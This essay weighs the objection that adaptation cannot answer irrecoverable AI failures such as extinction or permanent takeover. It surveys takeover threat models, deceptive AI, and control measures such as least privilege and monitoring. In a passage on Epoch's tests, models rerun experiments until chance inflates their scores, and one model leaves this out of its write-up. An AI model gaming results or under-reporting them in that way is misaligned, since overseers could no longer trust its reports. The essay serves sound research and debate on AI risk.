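# How defensive accelerationists and normal-technology advocates answer the objection from irrecoverable failure

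## The objection from irrecoverable failure, and whom it is aimed at

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), adaptation means changing defences, institutions and habits in response to the technology instead of restricting the technology itself. Societies have adapted to many earlier dangerous inventions. Road deaths rose with the number of motor vehicles for much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing and cars had not become slower. The newsletter *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* attributes the fall to a range of social and technical measures, including adaptation.

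Several groups of researchers and technologists broadly agree on handling advanced AI by building defences, learning from incidents and recovering from harm. Their critics object that this approach fails if a catastrophe kills everyone or puts AI systems permanently in charge, because nobody could then recover or act on what they had learned.

### Adaptation and resilience

Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, or spread into use. They divide adaptive measures into those that avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy their effects. For cyberterrorism, one of their examples, that could mean deterring attackers, patching software so that attacks fail, and restoring systems from backups when attacks succeed. They argue that restricting AI becomes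 less feasible as more developers can build it, and that restriction blocks good uses along with bad ones. They nonetheless offer adaptation as a complement to restriction.

Such measures depend on resilience, which the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor borrow this definition in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They extend it beyond coping with damage by separating shocks from harms. The theft of a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) is a shock, which may or may not lead to harm. Resilience in their sense includes making harm less likely when a shock comes, as well as limiting the harm that does occur. It therefore covers both hardening, the defensive work that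 people do before an attack or accident so that it does little or no damage, and recovery, which means restoring what was lost.

### The argument and its sources

The objection runs as follows:

1. Adaptation corrects failures after they occur.
2. Advanced AI could cause a failure after which no correction is possible.
3. That failure could arrive before smaller ones have taught us enough to stop it.
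4. Defences built in advance would not reliably stop it.
5. So adaptation is not enough, and such failures must be prevented at their source.

The conclusion makes two claims, that adaptation is not enough and that prevention at the source is the right response. The four premises, if true, establish only the first. The second depends on whether prevention can work and what people would have to give up for it, and none of the premises establishes either.

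The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the core of the argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), two decades before the current debate. He sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly each person suffers). Victims of an endurable risk can recover or cope, while a terminal risk annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and one of Bostrom's examples was a superintelligence with badly chosen goals. He argued that people's institutions and intuitions come from managing epidemics, industrial accidents and wars by trial and error. With an existential risk "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so societies need foresight and a willingness to bear the costs of acting early. Bostrom allowed that milder versions of a disaster sometimes help, as small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the odds of a species-ending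 one, but he saw no such precedent for most of the serious existential risks.

Premise 3 owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment here means giving an AI goals that do not lead it to kill or overpower people. The critical try comes when developers first run a system capable enough to kill everyone if they have failed. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems will provide many kinds of information beforehand, but he claims that some problems will not show up in them. For example, an AI might behave well in order to deceive its programmers, or it might have a real option to kill and replace them, which may not happen until the AI is already dangerous. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their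 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this to making a colleague mock dictator of a town. Since the residents can still throw him out, the test reveals little about what he would do with a country and its army.

Yudkowsky restated the case in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), with examples from engineering and war. In one example, NASA's engineers had designed the Viking 1 Mars lander so that they could fix faults from Earth by sending software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could never receive another. The error destroyed the means of correcting errors, which is the situation premise 2 describes.

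His example for premise 4 is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 based on the lessons of the First World War. French commanders thought an army would need at least three days to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move troops into position. In May 1940 the German army crossed too quickly for them to do so, and France fell. This is limited evidence because one failed defence does not show that defences generally fail. France also eventually recovered because undefeated allies liberated it, whereas there would be no such allies after a global failure.

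Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the risk of AI takeover seriously, examined the idea of a critical try in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) and found it less decisive than it sounds. By definition, nobody learns from an existential failure, but this matters only if the failure is reasonably likely. A person who sips from a new bottle of water also gets only one try at not drinking deadly poison, but poisoning is unlikely. People can still learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe, such as an attempted takeover by an AI that is caught. Engineers also sometimes succeed on the first attempt, as with the Moon landing, after working in safer settings that resemble the real one closely enough.

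The disagreement over premise 3 is therefore about how far lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to dangerous ones. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay called this dispute quantitative and said the essay offered nothing to help estimate the quantity. That seems right, since the examples of space probes and fortifications show that lessons can fail to carry over, but not how often this would happen with AI.

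David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, states the conclusion most bluntly. In January 2026, a research project asked him and about 200 other contributors how societies could build resilience for an age of AI. Krueger (2026) answered that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in roughly five years unless the world changes course, and thinks extinction could be more likely than not. His remark by itself does little to show that resilience work is futile, since such work might lower the chance of extinction. Krueger grants that other measures may reduce the risk but denies that they can reduce it to an acceptable level. His case against relying on resilience depends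 on that denial, which is a version of premise 4.

### What counts as irrecoverable

An irrecoverable failure is one that destroys humanity's ability to correct it, such as extinction or permanent loss of control. Whether a failure is irrecoverable depends on whether people remain who can understand what went wrong and do something about it, not on the number of deaths.

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down power grids, banks and hospitals in several countries for weeks. Many people might die, but the failure would still be recoverable, because engineers could restore the systems, investigators could trace the cause, and governments could require better security. It could lead to an irrecoverable failure if, for instance, an AI used the attack to take over computers and nobody could then remove it from them.

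A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, would fall outside the definition unless it set off a wider and permanent collapse. Over seven billion people would survive, with most of the world's knowledge and many working laboratories and governments, so humanity could recover and prepare for the next outbreak. Bostrom classes the Black Death and the great influenza epidemics as endurable for this reason, and adds that endurable does not mean acceptable.

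A permanent AI takeover would be irrecoverable even if nobody died. People might live in comfort while AI systems controlled the infrastructure, the weapons and their own further development, and blocked every attempt to change the arrangement. If people regained control after ten years, the takeover would count as endurable, as Bostrom says of a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade. People living under a takeover might be unable to tell whether it was permanent. A takeover could also happen gradually. Krueger warns of gradual disempowerment as well as a quick "rogue AI" event, and in a gradual process each step might look correctable until too few people had the power to correct anything.

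The objection therefore applies only to a narrow class of outcomes, such as takeover or extinction. Adaptation could be the right policy for most other harms from AI and still be insufficient for these. A critic who points to ordinary cyberattacks, or even to terrible pandemics, may have a good argument that too many people would die while society learned from failure, but that is a different objection.

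### Three groups that rely on adaptation

Supporters of defensive accelerationism (d/acc) take their programme from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. His *My techno-optimism* (2023) argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed. The "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. Supporters want to speed up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, from air filtering to secure software, without handing more power to a central authority. Buterin does not regard AI as just another technology, and he worries about both extinction and irreversible human disempowerment. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he described an early form of this objection as the most compelling criticism he had received. It held that human-level AI may be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that, so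 building good defences would take too long, and somebody would also have to slow the dangerous work.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the proponents of the normal-technology view, expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people and organizations keeping control throughout. They make resilience their main strategy against catastrophic risks and reject nonproliferation, the attempt to limit how many actors can build or obtain powerful AI. Their forecast describes what they consider the median outcome and excludes military AI. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay that Asterisk published in November 2025, they and several of their opponents agreed that the view would fail if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do on a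 computer, but faster and cheaper, including learning and working autonomously.

Proponents of diffusion-based safety rely on capabilities spreading gradually enough for defenders to prepare, and widely enough that no single actor dominates. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, is the founding text of this approach. She proposes using "adaptation buffers", the time between a capability first appearing in a leading model and becoming widely available. She is writing about misuse, such as terrorists using AI to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. An AI that acts against its own developer is a different problem, because the danger may begin with the leading model itself, before defenders have had that time to prepare.

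These groups overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor also count on slow diffusion, and they share Buterin's distrust of concentrated power. But they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and on its danger they are much further from Buterin than from Toner, who is concerned with misuse.

### Which premises the replies dispute

The normal-technology view disputes premises 2 and 3. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the possibility of an uncorrectable failure by distinguishing capability from power. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can stop AI systems from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe. They answer the claim that such a failure could come before people have learned enough from smaller ones by arguing that organizations extend trust in stages. People would shut down and redesign a robot that stole paperclips because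 its owner wanted them quickly, long before anyone gave it an important job. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the main counter-argument, that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. In such a loop, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. The resulting systems could overturn any estimate of what AI cannot do.

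Those who rely on warning dispute only premise 3. They can grant that an irrecoverable failure is possible, as long as precursor incidents (smaller, survivable failures of the same kind) reveal the danger first and institutions respond in time.

Hardening is a reply to premises 1 and 4. It shows that premise 1 is false as a general description, because much adaptation happens before any failure, but a critic can limit premise 1 to recovery and rest the case on premise 4, the claim that advance defences would not reliably hold. The two sides sometimes discuss the same defence. In Yudkowsky's illustration of how a superintelligence could kill everyone, the AI emails DNA sequences to firms that send back proteins, and Narayanan and Kapoor want screening at about that stage of bioweapon production. Yudkowsky presents this route as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, so closing it would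 not reassure him. Carlsmith is more hopeful that good defences and widely distributed power could keep any single AI from being able to take over, but finds it harder to rule out many AIs doing so together, especially if some of those AIs serve as the defences.

Supporters of mixed strategies accept part of the conclusion. They would leave most harms to adaptation and prevent a narrow class of the worst ones at the source. Buterin prefers legal liability, but if something stronger proved necessary, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Narayanan and Kapoor are warier of restriction, but they want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from their forecast. The Knight Institute's later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear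 nonproliferation required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, and that enforcement was feasible at all because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Buterin's plan would similarly depend on industrial-scale AI hardware, and it would no longer be effective if dangerous systems could run on machines that governments cannot find.

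## The argument that AI spreads too slowly for sudden catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute premise 3 by arguing that AI will enter consequential work gradually enough for people to notice failures and correct them. They dispute premise 2 by arguing that people can withhold dangerous power from even very capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) separate these arguments in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Slow diffusion mainly supports their economic forecast, while their case for safety rests mainly on human control, and a reader could accept either argument without the other.

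### From invention to diffusion

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divide the path from a technical advance to its social effects into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows.

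The stages can move at different speeds. A laboratory might train a better language model in months, and a software firm might soon build it into a tool that reads patients' records. But a hospital would still have to test the tool, pay for it and train its staff. Before most hospitals could rely on it, managers might have to reorganize jobs and legislators might have to change the rules on liability.

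Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people use a system, not when it is developed. They therefore consider the speed of research a poor guide to the speed of social change. They think this would hold even if research accelerated without limit. The long path from development to widespread use also gives companies, regulators and users many chances to intervene. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. It led to new curbs, such as circuit breakers that automatically halt trading.

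### Why consequential uses have spread slowly

Their evidence begins with software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child, so that institutions can make decisions about them. They had earlier listed about 50 such applications. Most used simple, decades-old statistical models, and none used transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

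They attribute much of this delay to safety, because complex models are hard to test under all the conditions they will meet. For example, the hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. The model was therefore partly detecting that a doctor had recognized the illness, information it would not have when a warning could still help.

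The Epic case is a good reason to be cautious about complex models, but it is weaker evidence that institutions will be cautious, because hospitals used the tool with the flaw still in it. The failure was correctable because doctors could see the missed cases and false alerts, and because the tool could not stop them from switching it off.

Self-driving cars illustrate a different delay, the time it takes to gather real-world experience safely. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions and the resulting data improves the software. For cars this took more than two decades, because developers could not safely make each round of driving much larger than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever errors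 have serious consequences and simulation is a poor substitute for experience. They add that organizations leave much of their knowledge unwritten, and that some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, which societies rightly restrict.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project reply that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They argue that the two decades reflect how much data current AI needs, and that future systems may need far less. This is a fair point about learning, but a manufacturer must also prove that its car is safe. Serious crashes are rare, so that proof takes a lot of driving, however quickly the software learns. A developer who didn't have to prove anything to a regulator would not face this delay.

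Electrification is the historical model for the argument. Paul David, an economic historian, found that electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from switching to electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Firms in many industries had to discover these arrangements by experiment.

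David's account explains why benefits can arrive late, but it is a poor guide to when disasters will happen. Productivity statistics describe an average across the economy, and a catastrophe does not depend on what the average firm does. A fatal accident at Edison's power station could have happened before factories changed their layout. Slow diffusion limits the number of places where an AI system could fail badly, which helps a great deal with ordinary accidents but much less with a catastrophe that a single failure could cause.

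### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument about control by defining power as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that power matters for the effects of AI, while intelligence does not. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them the ability to alter the planet's climate. In that sense, Narayanan and Kapoor write, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

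Narayanan and Kapoor then describe how AI might lead to disaster if rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, between capability and power. An AI that can design a chemical plant cannot run one unless somebody gives it access to the controls. The Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes Narayanan as saying that power depends on both the AI system and its environment, and "that environment is something that we control".

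Narayanan and Kapoor's methods for controlling AI come largely from existing engineering. Auditors can examine a system before deployment, and operators can monitor it afterwards. Under the principle of least privilege, a system receives only the access its task requires. Fail-safes return it to a safe state when it malfunctions, and designers can make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a human to approve every action, because the reviewer would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor. They expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work.

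They also expect commercial pressure to help, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Among self-driving companies, the cautious Waymo prospered, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They acknowledge that social media went differently. Its harms were hard to trace to particular products, companies neglected safety, and regulators were slow. An AI quietly gaining influence would be more like social media, because no single visible crash would alert its customers.

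Narayanan and Kapoor also question the idea of superintelligence, because they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. Chess is an exception, because speed decides the result and a human partner adds almost nothing. They think few real tasks resemble chess, and in 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

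The AI Futures Project answers that comparisons of intelligence can be unclear in close cases and still be obvious in extreme ones. Nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but both were cleverer than a tree shrew. Its researchers also see no reason why the limits of forecasting or persuasion should lie at the current human level. Narayanan and Kapoor think this reply overlooks their premise that people's abilities will grow as their tools improve.

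This part of the dispute matters less than it may seem, because an AI could cause a catastrophe without surpassing every team of people with good tools. It could be enough for the AI to be faster, better informed or more careful than the particular people supervising it. But a brilliant system with no access to anything important might do little damage, so the claim about control depends on what access people will grant.

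On that question, Narayanan and Kapoor are partly making a recommendation. They call AI as normal technology a prescription as well as a prediction in their original essay. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) considers a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people. He thinks that future would be dystopian whether or not the systems are aligned, and that people can prevent it, but only with hard work in policy and politics. Many of his opponents would welcome that work, but the reasons for doing it are not evidence that it will succeed.

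### The adopters who set the pace

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), its researchers argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative users of AI, but that the most aggressive users will determine how fast it spreads.

Their leading example is the chatbot Grok. In July 2025, after an update by the social network X, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent and sexual abuse for hours. X briefly took it down, and after it returned, millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The episode counts against the expectation that companies will test systems thoroughly before releasing them to the public. It is weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because Grok controlled little beyond its own posts, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already described similar embarrassments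 at Microsoft and Google as failures in low-stakes uses.

The other examples concern people who adopted AI without waiting for their employers. A hospital might spend months negotiating to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot between appointments. The AI Futures researchers cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

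Narayanan and Kapoor respond that a company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users turned to them on a given day. Most doctors in a survey by the American Medical Association said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices also discourage doctors from handing over their decisions to AI.

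These figures weaken the claim that AI had already transformed medicine by 2025. They are weaker evidence against the worry about aggressive adopters, since a few can use AI heavily even when average use is low. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that instant deployment has removed a buffer people had when they first went online in the 1990s, when high prices and slow connections gave them years to learn. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because habits and organizations still take time to change. However, a person who wants to misuse an AI system needs access to it and does not need an organization to change its habits.

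The AI Futures researchers also think that adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces matters more than adoption across the whole economy. AI companies are lightly regulated, know the technology better than anyone and can use a new model as soon as it works. Politicians and their staff can consult a chatbot without a formal decision to adopt it. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth 800 million dollars with four AI companies in 2025. The researchers accept that factories and robots will take longer, but they expect AI to help overcome the obstacles there too.

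Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI aside because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. This limit is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it leaves a large gap in an answer to premise 2. Armed forces have strong reasons to give AI systems dangerous capabilities, and rivalry may push them to do so quickly. The AI Futures researchers add that the military relies on commercial AI developers, so military competition may also keep governments from restraining the civilian industry.

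### Self-improvement and the limits outside the laboratory

The distinction between development and deployment is hardest to defend when AI companies use their own models internally. A company that lets a model write code, run experiments and help design its successor has deployed it in one of the most consequential jobs available, even if no customer has seen it. The kind of reorganization that took factories decades would not slow this down.

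The AI Futures Project expects such use to produce recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that the automation of AI research would increase gradually. The AI Futures researchers agree that there will be no sudden break, but deny that this is reassuring. They write that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, and nobody would want to ski down it. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, while something that doubles every month does so in ten months. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law could keep up only with the slower growth, even though both are smooth.

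Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove obstacles that lie outside the system. In his keynote, Narayanan distinguished recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and he thinks none of them implies any of the others. He believes recursive self-improvement is achievable in the laboratory, but the phrase could describe anything from an automated search for small technical improvements to a replacement for the worldwide community of AI researchers. He expects early versions to improve speed and efficiency, which a computer can check, more than creativity, which nobody knows how to measure well. Even an excellent AI scientist could not cure cancer from a data centre, because new treatments need clinical trials that often involve thousands of patients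 and take 10 to 15 years.

The clinical trial is a good example of an obstacle to benefits but a less useful example of an obstacle to harm, because trials take years mainly to show that a treatment is safe and effective, and an attacker doesn't need to show either. Some harmful plans would still require slow physical steps, such as obtaining materials or building equipment. Others, such as copying a model's weights or breaking into a computer network, might require very few. The claim that the outside world slows everything down therefore has to be checked separately for each route to catastrophe. The AI Futures researchers also expect that a company with superintelligence could use it to influence officials and get past regulation, which would remove some of the obstacles.

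### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

The joint Asterisk essay gives the clearest account of when the normal-technology view would fail. Its writers, including three who also wrote *AI 2027*, agree that AI will behave broadly like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over can usually move to other tasks, and the parts of a process that AI cannot do will slow down the rest. Neither would hold after strong AGI arrived, because it could learn the new tasks too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept that if strong AGI is deployed within the decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

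They do not expect this to happen. They regard strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together, and doubt that a company could produce it in the laboratory by making language models larger. They think it would have to emerge through feedback from the real world, which would slow its development. If it did emerge gradually, their framework might remain useful during the transition, but they say that no one can now foresee or plan for the endpoint. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI.

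The concession makes the normal-technology view easier to test, but the test could come too late to guide policy. A society that held the view until strong AGI was deployed might not have time left to try another approach. The wording also leaves open what would follow if a company developed strong AGI and used it only internally. The joint essay states the shared view that rapid gains made in secret would be dangerous.

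Recursive self-improvement (RSI) could provide an earlier signal. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved". Elsewhere in the guide they maintain that the thesis would survive RSI. The two statements are compatible if RSI would reduce their confidence in the thesis without refuting it, but it is unclear how much their confidence would fall. They also warn that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale.

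By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and he gave recursive self-improvement as an example. That November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Among other things, it will measure progress towards self-improvement to give early warning of its effects. They still expect the pace of human and organizational change to limit how fast society transforms.

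### A forecast about the median outcome

Narayanan and Kapoor attached no probabilities to their median outcome or to the alternatives. Someone whose median forecast is that AI will take forty years to transform the economy could still see a one-in-ten chance that it will take less than ten. The median may be the right thing for a firm to know when planning its investments, but the one-in-ten chance may matter more to a society trying to avoid extinction.

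To refute premise 2, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that no AI system will gain enough power to cause an irrecoverable failure, or that the chance of this is too small to matter. They argue that people can withhold such power, but this does not show that everyone will. Their original essay describes one way this could go wrong, in which a company is so large that its failure "might take down civilization with it". They treat this mainly as a reason to prevent concentrations of power. They also call catastrophic misalignment speculative, but that is a separate argument about how to treat uncertain risks.

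The reply is stronger against premise 3. If strong AGI remains decades away and people extend access to AI in small steps, there should be time for many survivable failures and for institutions to respond to them. But this holds only if the most reckless companies and armed forces also move slowly enough, and average adoption figures cannot show whether they will.

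## What measurements of AI progress and adoption show

Until 2026, outsiders could do little more than guess how much AI companies sped up development by using their own models for research. That August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### The pace of development at Anthropic

The investigation of AI research and development (R&D) led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public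 information from the published report.

The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests into a single scale. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, and added that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

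Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. The tests are also becoming too easy for the best models, which makes further gains harder to see. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with METR's own tests of public models.

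METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the change, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

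Public models alone would have given weaker evidence of acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that they fit a pattern in which progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

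### What a doubling would require

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calculates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI progress comes from more training compute and better methods, and AI assistance mainly speeds up improvements in methods. If each source used to contribute half of all progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

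Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour if computing power stays the same. Doubling the rate then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

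These results depend heavily on the starting figure. With METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers, methods would have to improve 1.8 times as fast by the same reasoning, which would take a little over three times the labour before allowing for harder discoveries.

Cotra's larger worry is that the process could reinforce itself, since faster researchers build better AI, which speeds them up further. A naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. One year of acceleration is weak evidence for that forecast, because a shortage of computing power for experiments or of good new ideas could slow the process. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for such obstacles and found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of these obstacles.

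### A threshold that Anthropic expects to pass

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which Zinner (2026) describes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one year, relative to both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the difference, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic could also meet the threshold with a single model able to replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, but it does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to that.

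On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended investor prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. It did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. The announcement is therefore a forecast by a company with unusually good information, and outsiders cannot check it. It adds little independent support to METR's estimate, which relied on much of the same internal data.

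A good reason to let expectations count is that test scores rise only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for them would always act late. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

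Anthropic also told investors in November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. A regulator who sees only released models would probably notice even later. Any plan to change course once rapid self-improvement becomes visible may therefore begin only after that self-improvement is well under way.

### What AI cannot yet do alone

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published less impressive results on automated research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) describes a test of whether AI can make a discovery comparable to one that human researchers had recently made, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The test used two models that had never seen this technique, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The researchers gave each model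 a strong existing method and asked it to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialized chip and no internet access.

Sol achieved 15 per cent of the gain from the human technique, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's result was 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower and seemed to copy earlier work. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, although their own reasoning identified that this would inflate the results. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A company that used these models for research would need people to check every finding, which would reduce the time saved.

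The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human paper. Neither model matched its results, so models had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as inventing one. However, Epoch tested only one discovery, and its researchers think recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors graded the resulting research and rejected both pieces. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, uses two case studies to argue that most tests of automated research cover only narrow tasks where success is easy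 to verify. The same criticism applies to the index that METR used.

These findings are compatible with METR's because Epoch and Kirgis tested AI working alone, while METR measured the progress of a company in which people and AI work together. An assistant that cannot run a project can still write the code, launch the experiments and save a researcher most of the week. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". If choosing good questions and judging results remain human work, those tasks will eventually limit the acceleration, though nobody has shown at what point.

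### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 predictions offer a different test, beginning with the one that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at geopolitical forecasting.

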